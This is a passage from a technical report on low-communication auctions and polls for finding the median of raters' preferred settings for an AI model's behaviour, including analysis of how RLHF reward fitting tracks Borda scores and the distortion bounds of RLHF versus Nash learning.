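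This method doesn't save bits in a small auction. With the five bidders above, a sample of the three at 20, 50 and 90 gives a price of 50. The bidder at 35 drops out, the one at 110 stays, and the two remaining bidders, at 90 and 110, send sealed bids. The total is 37 bits, two more than if everyone had sent a sealed bid at the start.

### Honesty over several rounds

A bidder in the sampling auction does best to answer honestly as long as the others do, whatever their values are. Economists call this *ex-post incentive compatibility*. A bidder with the highest value in the sample can't influence the announced price. Any other sampled bidder faces a final price at or above their own value, so they gain nothing by staying in. A bidder outside the sample should stay exactly when their value is above the price, because the price won't fall if the others are honest.

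Strategyproofness is a stronger requirement, because honesty must be best whatever the others do, even if they act senselessly. When all bidders submit sealed bids at the same time, the two requirements are equivalent. Over several rounds they can differ, because people can react to what has already happened. Anagnostides and colleagues give an example in which everyone but Ann plans to answer honestly until only a few bidders remain, and then to act as if the item were worthless to them. If Ann's value is modest and she answers honestly, she drops out early, but if she pretends to have an enormous value, she is still there when the others give up and gets the item for nothing. The seller can prevent this and make the auction strategyproof by treating each announced price as a minimum for all later ones.

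Bidders can recognise honesty as the best choice more easily if the seller runs a small English auction within each sample. The whole procedure is then *obviously strategyproof*, meaning that whenever a bidder has to answer, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of a lie. But each small English auction can take c × 2^k bits. With k = 7 and samples of 100, that is 12,800 bits, which is practical. With k = 32 it is about 430 billion, so a million bidders would use far fewer bits by sending sealed bids. The formula (1 + ε)n still holds for large enough populations, but they would have to be far larger than any real one.

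Kress and Boutilier (2004), in *A Study of Limited-Precision, Incremental Elicitation in Auctions*, considered auctions in which bidders report their values with gradually increasing precision. They proved that under a few natural conditions, only ascending auctions give every bidder a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. One of these conditions is that bidders leave once they clearly can't win. The bisection auction lets the price fall and is still strategyproof, but it breaks this condition, since the bidder at 90 had to keep answering after losing.

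### Several items in one message

Suppose the seller has g different items, and a bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for its items. The seller could hold g separate sampling auctions, which would take about g bits from each bidder. Anagnostides and colleagues show that holding the auctions at the same time reduces this to almost one bit per bidder.

Giving the most common answer the shortest code keeps the average reply close to one bit. With large samples, nearly everyone drops out of every auction in the first round, so a single 0 can mean "out of everything". Only a bidder who wants to stay in at least one auction sends a longer message, with one bit per item. With g items and samples of size c, the share of such bidders is at most about 2g/(c + 1). For five items and samples of 1,000, that is 1%, and the first round's replies average no more than 1.04 bits. The sample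 has to grow with the square of the number of items to keep this average close to one, so the method suits a handful of items and very many bidders.

### One bit and no second chance

The sampling auction makes no mistakes, but a few bidders have to send many bits. In *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication*, Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal (2007) limit every bidder to the same small number of bits and study how much value is lost. One motivating example is an auction to route a single internet packet, where only a bit or two may be available for the bid.

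In the simplest case, Alice and Bob have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each may send one bit. The winner's value would average 2/3 if the seller could always find the higher value, and 1/2 if the seller tossed a coin. Suppose the seller instead asks Alice whether her value is above 1/3 and Bob whether his is above 2/3, and lets Bob win unless Alice says yes and Bob says no. The average is then 0.648, and no one-bit auction does better. The more obvious rule, which asks both whether their value is above 1/2 and tosses a coin if they agree, gives 0.625.

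The two different thresholds divide the scale into three parts. If Alice and Bob are in different parts, the one who values the item more wins. For example, if Alice is in the middle third and Bob is in the bottom third, she says yes, he says no, and she gets the item. A mistake is possible only when both are in the same third. When both thresholds are at 1/2, a mistake is possible whenever both are in the same half, which happens more often, and the average mistake loses more value.

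If Bob says no, his value averages 1/3, so Alice should get the item exactly when hers is above 1/3. If Alice says yes, her value averages 2/3, so Bob should get the item exactly when his is above 2/3. The prices also give both of them a reason to answer truthfully. When Alice wins, she pays 1/3. When Bob wins, he pays 2/3 if Alice said yes and nothing if she said no.

If each bidder can send one of M messages, giving the bidders different thresholds divides the scale into 2M − 1 parts, and the average loss is 1/(6(2M − 1)²). Using the same thresholds for every bidder gives only M parts and an average loss of 1/(6M²).

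| Bits per bidder | Loss with different thresholds | Loss with equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0185 | 0.0417 |
| 2 | 0.0034 | 0.0104 |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0.0026 |

For any fixed number of bidders and any known distributions of values, Blumrosen and colleagues show that the loss can fall at least as fast as 1/M². Each extra bit doubles M, so it cuts the loss to about a quarter or less. If the seller doesn't know the distributions, evenly spaced thresholds guarantee a loss of at most 1/M, and no method can guarantee a loss of a smaller order. Good prior knowledge therefore helps a great deal when each person gives only one or two bits.

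If each of n bidders sends one bit, the best rule works like a series of take-it-or-leave-it offers at falling prices. The first bidder faces the highest price, and the item goes to the first person who accepts. If values are uniformly distributed, the loss falls at least as fast as 1/n, but only as fast as (log n)/n when everyone has the same threshold.

Letting bidders speak in turn helps a little. If Bob hears Alice's bit before he sends his own, the average rises from 0.648 to 0.653. But the saving in bits is limited, because n bidders can always match a multi-round auction by simultaneously sending messages n times as long.

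### When short answers are not enough

These savings depend on how simple the preferences are. If a bidder's value for one item depends on which others they get, as with radio licences for neighbouring regions, a full description needs a value for every bundle, which is more than a billion numbers for 30 items. Nisan and Segal (2006) prove in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that no protocol avoids this problem in general, even if everybody is honest. Any exchange of messages that finds the best allocation must also reveal prices that justify it, and unrestricted preferences require a price for every bundle. The number of bits still grows exponentially with the number of items if the seller only wants to guarantee a larger share of the possible value than they would get by selling everything as one lot.

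An auction can need fewer bits when bidders' preferences are restricted. If the items are identical, so that bidders care only how many they get, the number of bits needed to come within any fixed percentage of the best allocation grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. Raters' preferences over behaviour scales can also be simpler or more complex, depending on whether the scales interact. Under ℓ1 distance, a rater's dissatisfaction is a sum over scales, like the additive values in the auction with g items. If a rater's preferred level of detail depends on how cautious the model is, their preferences are more like those of someone bidding for bundles.

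Honesty can also require extra bits, because the seller needs enough information to set the right payments as well as to find the winner. Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, give an example with two bidders. The first states a value, and the second replies with one bit saying whether theirs is higher, which is enough to find the winner. But if the first bidder wins, they should pay the second bidder's value, which the seller doesn't know. The first bidder will exaggerate if winning is free and understate if they must pay the value they stated. Fadel and Segal prove that no payments based on this exchange would keep the first bidder honest.

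For rules that choose the best allocation, incentive compatibility requires only modest extra communication, since the seller can ask everyone to report their value for the final result and base the payments on that. For other rules, Fadel and Segal showed that the increase is at most exponential but left open whether it could be that large for ex-post incentive compatibility. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, constructed a two-player case in which it is. One player's private information is a string of N bits, and the outcome depends on only one of them. Honest players need to exchange only on the order of log N bits. But the payments that would keep the other player honest are numbers that can encode the whole string, so computing them takes on the order of N bits. They also found a second exponential gap,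 between ex-post incentive compatibility and full strategyproofness.

Both gaps concern rules that the seller must carry out exactly. An approximate result might take fewer bits, and for a long time nobody could show that having to give bidders a reason to be honest made approximation harder. Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2020) gave the first proof that it does, in *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions*. They considered two bidders who each value a bundle at the largest of several additive totals, and allowed a number of bits that grows only polynomially with the number of items. If the bidders are honest, the seller can guarantee 3/4 of the highest possible total value. If the auction has to give them a reason to be honest and can't use randomness, it can guarantee at most 3/4 − 1/240 of that value.

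Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, found a larger gap with three bidders, some of whom may want only one particular set of items. An auction can reach half of the maximum if the bidders are simply honest, but can guarantee no more than about 0.366 of it if it has to motivate their honesty. Both results use the ex-post standard. Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, compares this with a stricter standard, under which honesty must be best whatever the others do. When a higher price for one item never makes bidders want less of the others, a seller can find the best allocation with reasonable communication under the ex-post standard. Under the stricter standard, the worst-case shortfall of an auction that doesn't use chance grows with the number of items g, at least like the seventh root of g/log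 g, which rules out any fixed guarantee.

The caution setting has no bundles or payments, so these lower bounds don't apply to it directly. But the distinction between the two standards of honesty matters to a developer who polls people in several rounds. If everyone answers a fixed set of questions at the same time, nobody can react to anyone else's answers, so the two standards are equivalent.

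### Finding an extreme and finding a quantile

In another auction in the paper by Anagnostides and colleagues, the seller has enough identical units for a fixed share of the bidders, say the top tenth, and each bidder wants one. The seller announces two prices, one just above and one just below the value at which the top tenth begins. Bidders above the higher price win, those below the lower price drop out, and the few in between go on to another round. This also takes about (1 + ε)n bits. The seller can find the first pair of prices by a binary search on small samples, using a number of bits that doesn't depend on n. The remaining bits are used to find out which bidders are on which side, a step that a poll can leave out.

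The median is a quantile, like the boundary of the top tenth, but a developer estimating it doesn't need to know which raters are on which side.

Unlike the median, the highest value can't be estimated reliably from a small sample. On average, about 0.1% of the population has a higher value than the best bid in a sample of 1,000. In a population of ten million, that is about 10,000 people, any of whom might value the item far more. A seller who must be certain of finding the highest bidder has to hear from everyone.

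An objective that depends on the unhappiest person has the same problem. Suppose that all ten million people want a caution setting of 20, except for one who wants 120. A setting of 70 would be best for the unhappiest person, because it leaves everyone 50 steps from what they want. A sample of 1,000 misses the exception 99.99% of the time. The developer then sees only answers of 20, and any sensible rule gives 20, because everyone might want that. This leaves the exception 100 steps away, twice the minimum of 50. Adopting the ideal point of one random person also never does worse than twice the minimum, so the other 999 raters do not improve the guarantee.

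The developer could instead search for the two extremes as the sampling auction does, using little more than one bit from each of the ten million people. But a poll lacks the payments that keep bidders honest in an auction. Of the five raters in the first section, the one at 110 could claim 127 and move the midpoint between the extremes from 65 to 73.5 without paying anything.

A developer worried about unhappy users can avoid asking everybody by aiming at a percentile instead of the most cautious user. In about 95% of random samples of 1,000 users, the sample's 95th percentile falls between the population's 93.6th and 96.4th percentiles, however many millions of users there are. The developer then knows roughly where the most cautious 5% begin, but not how far beyond that point the most extreme of them lie.

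## Finding the median with a few bits per person

The guarantees for the median of a random sample assume that every sampled rater states an ideal point in full, which takes 7 bits on the caution scale. But the developer can find the median with fewer bits, because it is mostly enough to know which side of the median each person is on, and threshold questions can reveal that.

Suppose the developer wants a rank error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. An error of that size allows an excess social cost of 22% in the worst population, but only 1% if ideal points are spread evenly. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample of 738 people is enough. The developer can ask the same 738 people every threshold question, or ask each person only one question and recruit new people for the next question.

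### The panel poll

In a *panel poll*, the developer first asks everyone whether their ideal point is above 63. The answers show which half of the scale contains the panel's median. Anyone whose ideal point is in the other half can stop, because the developer already knows which side of the median they are on. The developer asks the rest whether their ideal point is above the middle of the remaining half, and so on for seven rounds.

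The five raters, at 20, 35, 50, 90 and 110, first answer whether they are above 63. Two say yes, so the median is 63 or lower, and these two drop out. The other three answer whether they are above 31. Only the rater at 20 says no, so that rater drops out. At the next threshold, 47, the rater at 35 drops out too. The rater at 50 answers four more questions to fix the exact setting. The whole process takes 5 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 14 bits, compared with 35 for five full reports.

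The result is exactly the panel's median, so every guarantee for the median of a sample still applies. (With an even number of people, the developer can look for the lower of the two middle ideal points.)

The number of bits depends on how opinion is spread. If ideal points are spread evenly, half of the remaining people drop out after each question, and 738 people give about 1,465 answers, or about two each. If everybody wants the same setting, nobody drops out and each person answers all seven questions, which makes 5,166 answers. If ideal points follow a bell curve centred on 70 with a standard deviation of 10, people give about 3.6 answers each on average, and about 8% of the panel answers all seven questions.

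### The relay poll

In a *relay poll*, each person answers one question. The first group says whether their ideal points are above 63, and the majority decides which half of the scale to keep. Each new group then says whether their ideal points are above the middle of the remaining range, and the majority halves it again. After seven groups, one setting remains.

The method comes from Anagnostides and colleagues' multi-unit auction with two announced prices. They find the prices by stochastic binary search, drawing a fresh random sample at each of the k levels. In this report's notation, they prove that 4k × ln(4k/δ)/γ² bits are enough. For k = 7 and γ = δ = 0.05, that is about 71,000 people with one bit each.

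They state this for auction prices. A poll for the median can manage with about a tenth as many people, by an argument that is an adaptation of theirs and doesn't appear in their paper. Call a group's majority badly wrong if it picks one side of a threshold when at least 55% of the population is on the other. Now suppose that no group is badly wrong and the search ends at 50. Some group's majority said that they were above 49, so more than 45% of the population wants 50 or higher. Another group's majority said that they were not above 50, so more than 45% wants 50 or lower. The rank error is therefore below 5%. (If the search ends at 0 or 127, one of the two conditions holds automatically.)

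By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a group of c people is badly wrong is at most e^(−2cγ²). To keep the total for k groups below δ, each group needs

c ≥ ln(k/δ) / (2γ²)

people. Here that is 989 people per group, or 6,923 in all.

The original bound is larger because it covers two estimates, requires every sample to be accurate to within half the permitted error, and allows for mistakes in both directions. The two estimates give the seller a lower and an upper price. The two searches take the same branches until a result is too close to call, and then they separate. A developer who wanted a range around the median as well as a single setting might accept the larger bound.

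Even 6,923 is more than necessary. With a normal approximation in place of Hoeffding's inequality, the relay poll needs about 4,200 people and the panel poll about 380. More efficient searches also exist. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) describes the problem as a row of biased coins, sorted by increasing chance of heads. The task is to find where that chance crosses a target, such as one half. In the poll, each threshold is a coin, and asking a random person about it is a flip of that coin.

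Their algorithm starts by treating every setting as equally likely to be the median. It asks the next person about the setting in the middle of that distribution, then raises the weight of the settings on the side the answer favours and lowers the weight of the rest. In this case, each weight would change by 10%. After many answers, a short second search picks the best of the settings it asked about. For 128 settings, the leading term of their upper bound is about 970 people, and their lower bound implies that no method of this kind can average fewer than about 790 in the worst case.

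But the smaller terms matter on a scale this short. In their simulations, the algorithm beat plain repetition, the relay poll's method, only on rows of more than about 1,000 coins. With a billion coins, it needed 2.3 times fewer flips. They also estimate that the better of two earlier algorithms, which improve on plain repetition in theory, would beat it only on rows of more than 10^(10^11) coins. The simple relay poll is therefore a sensible choice for 128 settings.

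One-bit answers also make it easy to add privacy. In *Lightweight Protocols for Distributed Private Quantile Estimation* (Aamand, Boninsegna and colleagues, 2025), each person flips their answer with a fixed probability before sending it, so no single answer reveals much. If people flip 27% of answers, the relay poll needs about 4.7 times as many people, because a 55/45 split then looks like 52/48.

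Aamand and colleagues adapt Gretta and Price's search to this setting and change the threshold after every person. In a test with 2,500 simulated people and a scale of 262,144 positions, the adapted search came within four percentage points of the median's rank far more often than plain binary search did. The best single-round method needed more than 2,500 people to give a meaningful answer. The theory has a small gap because asking each person only once changes the mix of people who are left, but they prove that in a large population this shift stays within the permitted error.

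### Fewer rounds, more people

Seven rounds may take too long. The developer can shorten a relay poll by putting several thresholds to separate groups at the same time. With two rounds, for example, 11 thresholds cut the scale into 12 stretches, and 10 more find a single setting within one of them. The same argument as before gives these totals:

| Rounds | Thresholds used | People, one bit each |
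|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 6,900 |
| 3 | 13 | 14,500 |
| 2 | 21 | 25,400 |
| 1 | 127 | 199,000 |

The jump at the bottom comes from having to cover every threshold in advance. *Learning with Comparison Feedback* (Meister and Nietert, 2021) shows why choosing thresholds at random doesn't avoid this. Suppose either everyone wants 0 or everyone wants 1. Only the answer to "is it above 0?" differs between the two cases, so the poll needs enough people for somebody to be asked that question. The number of people must therefore grow in proportion to the number of settings.

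Cleverer one-bit questions can do better in a single round, but they still need more people than questions that depend on earlier answers. Aamand and colleagues prove that, under strong privacy, the number of people must grow almost with the square of the logarithm of the number of settings if everyone answers at once. If questions can depend on earlier answers, the number only needs to grow with the logarithm.

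A mean is easier to estimate quickly than a median. *One-Bit Distributed Mean Estimation with Unknown Variance* (2025) gives a procedure that collects one bit per person over two rounds. The organiser uses the first groups' answers to estimate a rough centre, then sends that number to the last group, whose questions depend on it.

A panel needs no extra people to finish in one round. Each member can answer all seven questions in one sitting, following their own path through the scale, for a total of 5,166 answers. Running the panel poll over seven rounds saves about 3,700 answers if ideal points are spread evenly, but the developer has to keep members available while others answer. For a paid panel of this size, that saving is probably not worth the trouble. The relay poll suits a developer who has millions of users and can show each of them one quick question but can't expect a second answer.

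The relay poll also assumes that every group comes from the same population. If cautious users mostly reply at weekends, a question asked on a Saturday can send the search into the wrong half, and later groups can't correct this. Meister and Nietert study an extreme version in which an adversary picks the order of people's ideal points. If the adversary can predict a procedure's questions, the procedure has an error that adding more people can't eliminate. Random thresholds still work, but need about as many people as the one-round poll.

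### Does honesty still pay?

The median is strategyproof when everyone reports at once, but it may not be when people are asked in steps, because they can learn from the questions how others have answered. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in *Vote Elicitation* that eliciting votes step by step gives voters extra opportunities to manipulate the result, and that a designer can avoid these by restricting the elicitation process.

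In the panel poll, it is enough for the developer to publish the next question but not the tallies. Suppose Ann's ideal point is 60, and her answer to the first question decides which half of the scale the developer keeps. If she honestly says no, there are just enough people at or below 63 for the median to be the highest of their ideal points. Ann is one of these people, so as long as she stays honest, the result will be between 60 and 63. If she says yes, it will be 64 or more. When her answer isn't decisive, a false yes has no effect on that round, but the developer will count her as above 63 from then on, which can only push the result further above 60.

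The same reasoning applies to every question and every ideal point, however the other members answer later, so the panel poll is fully strategyproof. If the developer published the tallies, panel members could base their later answers on them, and a lie that changed only the tally might benefit the member who told it.

Committees that vote in stages have a similar property. In *Voting Agendas and Preferences on Trees*, Kleiner and Moldovanu consider yes-or-no votes that each divide the remaining options into two connected groups, as a threshold divides a scale. They show that strategic voters then vote sincerely. In the working-paper version, they add that this holds whatever voters believe about one another.

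The relay poll doesn't have this protection. Suppose that half of the population wants 10, the other half wants 64, and Ann at 60 gives the deciding answer in the first group. If she says yes, the search continues between 64 and 127 and ends at 64, four steps from her ideal point. If she honestly says no, it continues between 0 and 63. Every later threshold from 10 upwards then splits the new group about evenly, so the result is more or less random and, on average, almost 28 steps from her ideal point.

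The panel poll avoids this because it still counts people who have dropped out, while the relay poll replaces them with a new group that can contradict the old one. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in their multi-unit auction, but the samples in that auction affect only how many bits it takes, whereas in the relay poll they determine the outcome.

The temptation is small in practice. Even if opinion is split exactly in half, Ann has only about a 2.5% chance of deciding the result in a group of 989. She would also need to know that opinion has a wide gap in the middle. But a developer who expects organised groups to try to influence the result has a reason to prefer the panel.

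### A pairwise choice as a threshold question

RLHF raters compare two responses, which under certain conditions is the same as answering a threshold question. Suppose the responses are at a and b on the caution scale, with a below b. If a rater's dislike of a response depends only on its distance from their ideal point, and grows equally in both directions, they prefer b exactly when their ideal point is above the midpoint, (a + b)/2.

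To find out whether someone's ideal point is above 63, the developer can therefore show them any two responses with a midpoint of 63.5, such as responses at 63 and 64, 50 and 77, or 0 and 127.

Comparing neighbouring options requires the weakest assumption, which is that preferences are single-peaked. Under that assumption, someone who prefers 64 to 63 has an ideal point of 64 or more. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2007) uses these comparisons to find a person's favourite option by bisection, which takes seven comparisons for 128 options. Finding a person's complete ranking takes at most 133 comparisons if their preferences are single-peaked, but can require at least 717 if their preferences are unrestricted. However, a rater may see no difference between responses at 63 and 64.

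A wider pair of responses is easier to judge, but the result depends more on raters minding too much and too little caution equally. Suppose they mind each step of excess caution twice as much as a step of too little. With the pair at 50 and 77, their choice switches at an ideal point of 68 instead of 63.5. With the pair at 0 and 127, it switches near 85, so everyone with an ideal point from 64 to 84 gives the wrong answer to the threshold question. A developer could check for this by showing several pairs with the same midpoint to similar groups. If the share that prefers the more cautious response changes with the width of the pair, either raters don't mind the two directions equally or they are struggling with the narrow pairs.

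The developer must also know where each response lies on the scale. It could, for example, generate both responses from the same prompt, with the model set to two known levels of caution. The prompt must produce different responses at the two settings, which a request for a bread recipe would not. When the order of the options is unknown, Conitzer's method requires learning one person's complete ranking first, and can then require up to 506 comparisons to learn each additional person's ranking.

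Finally, the two responses must differ on only one scale. Suppose a rater wants caution at 70 and detail at 50. One response has caution 50 and detail 40, and the other has caution 77 and detail 90. The ℓ1 distances are 30 and 47, so the rater picks the first response because of its detail, even though 70 is above the midpoint of the two caution levels, 63.5. Ordinary RLHF pairs often differ in many ways at once, so a developer can't simply reuse existing labels as answers to threshold questions.

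If these conditions hold, the panel poll works with pairwise choices instead of direct questions, and its members never have to think about numbers. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) describes another procedure, which doesn't use bisection. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes an option, and everyone votes between it and the previous winner. If preferences are single-peaked and everyone votes truthfully, this takes a few rounds to reach the option that beats all others, which on a line is the median. Two rounds are enough if preferences are spread symmetrically enough or the starting option isn't extreme.

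### The budget for twenty scales

A developer with 20 scales can run all the searches in parallel, so the number of rounds stays at seven. To be 95% sure that the rank error is within 5% on every scale at once, the developer needs a panel of 1,337 people instead of 738, or 1,588 people instead of 989 in each group of the relay poll. For the panel polls in the table, the lower figures assume evenly spread ideal points and the higher figures assume a unanimous panel.

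| Poll | People | Answers per person | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale, panel | 738 | 2 to 7 | 1,465 to 5,166 |
| One scale, relay | 6,923 | 1 | 6,923 |
| 20 scales, panel | 1,337 | 40 to 140 | 53,000 to 187,000 |
| 20 scales, relay, one question per scale | 11,116 | 20 | 222,000 |
| 20 scales, relay, one question per person | 222,320 | 1 | 222,000 |

At half a minute per comparison, a panel member would spend 20 to 70 minutes on all 20 scales. The original bound from Anagnostides and colleagues would require 1.4 million one-bit answers, even if 95% confidence were needed only for each scale separately.

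These figures assume that every answer is correct, and mistakes by raters would raise them. They are also for a guarantee about a single draw. If the developer only wants the average excess in social cost to stay within 5%, a panel of about 57 people is enough for any number of scales. For 20 scales, the panel would give at most 7,980 answers in total.

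## What RLHF computes from pooled comparisons

A poll for the median needs carefully chosen questions. Developers who use RLHF usually have a large pool of comparisons between responses that a language model happened to produce instead, and they fit one reward to all of them. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains that developers use preference data for questions with no right answer, such as which of two tones is kinder. Raters will often disagree about such questions. If they have different ideal points on a scale, which point does the fitted reward favour?

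The reward that RLHF learns from pooled comparisons is highest for the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons. That share depends on which other responses are in the pool, so the top response need not be the median of the raters' preferences.

### Why the reward follows the Borda score

A response's *Borda score* is the share of comparisons that it wins against the other candidates. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that Bradley–Terry scores put responses in the same order. Write P(y, z) for the share of raters who prefer response y to response z, and σ(t) for 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), so that the fitted model predicts a share of σ(r(y) − r(z)). At the best fit, a tiny change in r(y) no longer improves the predictions. Setting the derivative to zero gives

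average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z).

The left side is the share of comparisons that the model predicts y will win, which is always higher for a response with a higher r. The right side is the Borda score of y. Ranking responses by r therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a separate score for every response.

Suppose there are three responses, at 0, 2 and 3 on the caution scale. Of every 100 people, 55 have an ideal point of 0 and 45 have an ideal point of 2. The median is 0, with a social cost of 45 × 2 = 90, while choosing 2 would cost 55 × 2 = 110. If everyone always prefers the nearer response and each pair comes up equally often, the fit looks like this:

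| Pair | Share who prefer the first | Share the fitted reward predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 against 2 | 55% | 37% |
| 0 against 3 | 55% | 73% |
| 2 against 3 | 100% | 82% |

The response at 0 wins 55% of its comparisons. The response at 2 wins 72.5%, the average of 45% against 0 and 100% against 3, so it gets the highest reward. The fitted scores are 0.53 for the response at 2, 0 for the response at 0 and −0.99 for the response at 3. These scores reproduce each response's average win rate, but they don't match the share for any pair, because no set of scores can match all three. For example, they predict that 63% of people prefer 2 to 0, when only 45% do.

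Now remove the response at 3. Only the comparison between 0 and 2 is left, and 0 wins it with 55%. Nobody has changed their mind about 0 and 2. The response at 3 helped 2 because all 100 people prefer 2 to 3, including the 55 who like 0 best. (Those 55 could rescue 0 by claiming to prefer 3 to 2, so the rule also gives people a reason to lie.)

The last stage of RLHF can turn a small lead in reward into a large lead in probability. Under ideal conditions, it multiplies each response's probability in the starting model by e^(s × r), where r is the response's reward and s grows as the developer relaxes the penalty for moving away from that model. If the three responses start out equally likely, the one with a reward of 2 ends up with a probability of 55% when s is 1 and 93% when s is 5.

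### What else is in the pool

If the developer draws pairs at random from a pool of candidates, the response at 2 ranks above the one at 0 whenever more than a tenth of the pool lies at 3. That proportion depends on what the language model tends to write, not on what people want. If enough responses lie on one side, even a large majority can lose. Suppose 90 people want 0, 10 want 2, and the pool contains nine other responses spread between 2 and 4. The response at 0 wins 90% of its comparisons. The response at 2 wins 91%, because everyone prefers it to each of the other nine. Its social cost is 180, nine times the minimum.

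Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and each version counts as a separate candidate. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so that near-copies share one weight. This stops duplicates from changing the result, but it doesn't produce the median. If the possible responses run from 0 to 3, the responses at 0, 2 and 3 in the example get weights of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The response at 3 still has more than a tenth of the weight, and the response at 2 still wins.

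Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward then ranks responses by how many of these majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. In the example, 0 beats both of the others and comes first. Black proved that when preferences are single-peaked and people answer consistently, the median ideal point beats every alternative. Discarding the size of each majority therefore brings RLHF closer to the median. But the majority choice has to be reliable. With a 55/45 split and a fresh group of raters for each label, the top-ranked response changes from 2 to 0 only if each group has at least 19 raters.

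Real reward models also compute all scores from the same parameters, which lets them score responses that no rater has seen. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that the fitted reward can then rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. The parameters that fit many other comparisons well may get that pair wrong.

### When noise helps

So far, everyone in the example has always picked the nearer response. Real raters are less consistent, and this can bring the reward back to the median. Suppose each person's utility for a response is minus its distance from their ideal point, and they choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, where β measures how sharply their choices follow their utilities. The reward then favours 0, the median, if β is below about 0.94, and 2 if β is higher. At β = 0.94, a person picks the nearer of two responses about 72% of the time when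 it is one step nearer.

Noise in raters' choices helps because it reveals how strong their preferences are. Someone who barely prefers one response picks it slightly more than half the time, and someone with a stronger preference picks it more often. When differences in utility are small, the probability of picking the preferred response rises almost linearly with the difference, so the average win rate reflects the average difference in utility, and ranking by Borda score is the same as ranking by average utility.

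How often a person picks an option stops rising in proportion to how much they prefer it once the preference is strong. Someone who already picks their favourite 99% of the time can hardly pick it more often, even if they come to like it much more. Strong preferences therefore count for less than they should, and adding more raters can't correct this.

### Equal win rates, unequal benefits

In one example, people compare two responses, A and B, with utilities between 0 and 1 and β = 5. Just under 20% of people get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B. The rest get 0 from A and 0.1 from B. Someone in the minority picks A 99.3% of the time, and someone in the majority picks B 62.2% of the time. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves the probability only about four times as far from 50%. The two groups therefore cancel out, and each response wins half of the comparisons.

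But A's average utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. If we swap the names A and B, B has the higher average utility and the labels are still split evenly. A developer who collects one comparison from each of ten million people therefore learns very precisely that the win rate is 50%, but can't tell which response has the higher average utility.

Polling for the median doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that one step matters equally to everyone. Suppose that in the example with 0, 2 and 3, each step mattered 50% more to the people at 2. The total weighted distance from people's preferences would then be 135 for choosing 0 and still 110 for choosing 2, but everyone would answer every threshold question the same way as before.

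### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad this can get. They let people's utilities be any numbers between 0 and 1 and assume that everyone chooses with the same β. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility any choice could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. They calculate it for the worst possible population and an unlimited number of raters.

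If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For large β, this formula is close to β/2, which Gölz and colleagues write as (1/2 + o(1))β, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as β grows. The formula is the ratio of two slopes of the logistic curve. The first is the slope near zero, where the chance of being chosen rises by β/4 per unit of utility difference. The second is the average slope from 0 to 1, which is only σ(β) − 1/2. The ratio therefore measures how much more weak preferences count toward a win rate than strong ones, per unit of utility difference.

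The proof extends the example of A and B to many responses. A small minority loves one response, the majority mildly likes all the others, and every pairwise comparison splits evenly. With two responses, a developer could choose at random and get within a factor of about 1.4 of the best average utility. With a hundred, a random choice almost always misses the response the minority loves, and the factor is close to 2.5.

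*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this bound exactly. It uses no reward and treats the comparisons as a game between two players. Each player chooses a mix of responses, and the player whose response raters prefer wins. Training aims for an equilibrium, a mix that no other mix beats on average. Halpern and colleagues note that if one response beats every other by majority, the equilibrium is that response alone. In the example with 0, 2 and 3, that response is the median, 0.

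We can see why the bound holds in a few lines. For any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1, the shape of the logistic curve guarantees that

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) × u − (σ(β) − 1/2) × v.

Let u be a person's utility from the Nash mix and v their utility from the best response. The Nash mix wins at least half of its comparisons against any alternative, so the left side averages at least zero, and therefore the right side does as well. The average of v is then at most (β/4) / (σ(β) − 1/2) times the average of u, the same factor as in the lower bound.

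RLHF's winner has only beaten the field on average, so it might lose to the best response head to head. To relate the two, Gölz and colleagues have to compare each with a random third response. They use the inequality twice, and the factor is squared:

| β | Chance of picking utility 1 over utility 0 | Distortion of Nash learning, the lowest possible | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
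| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The upper bound on RLHF's distortion grows like β². Gölz and colleagues also prove a lower bound of (1 − o(1))β, so for large β RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's. Their results don't determine where RLHF's distortion falls between β and β².

More consistent raters make the worst case worse, because a perfectly consistent person's answers don't show how strong their preferences are. But careless raters have a drawback too, since noisier answers mean a developer needs more of them to get a reliable average.

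### Staying near the starting model

The bounds in the table apply when training can move the model any distance from the starting model, also called the *reference model*. With the usual penalty on that distance, the loss can be much larger.

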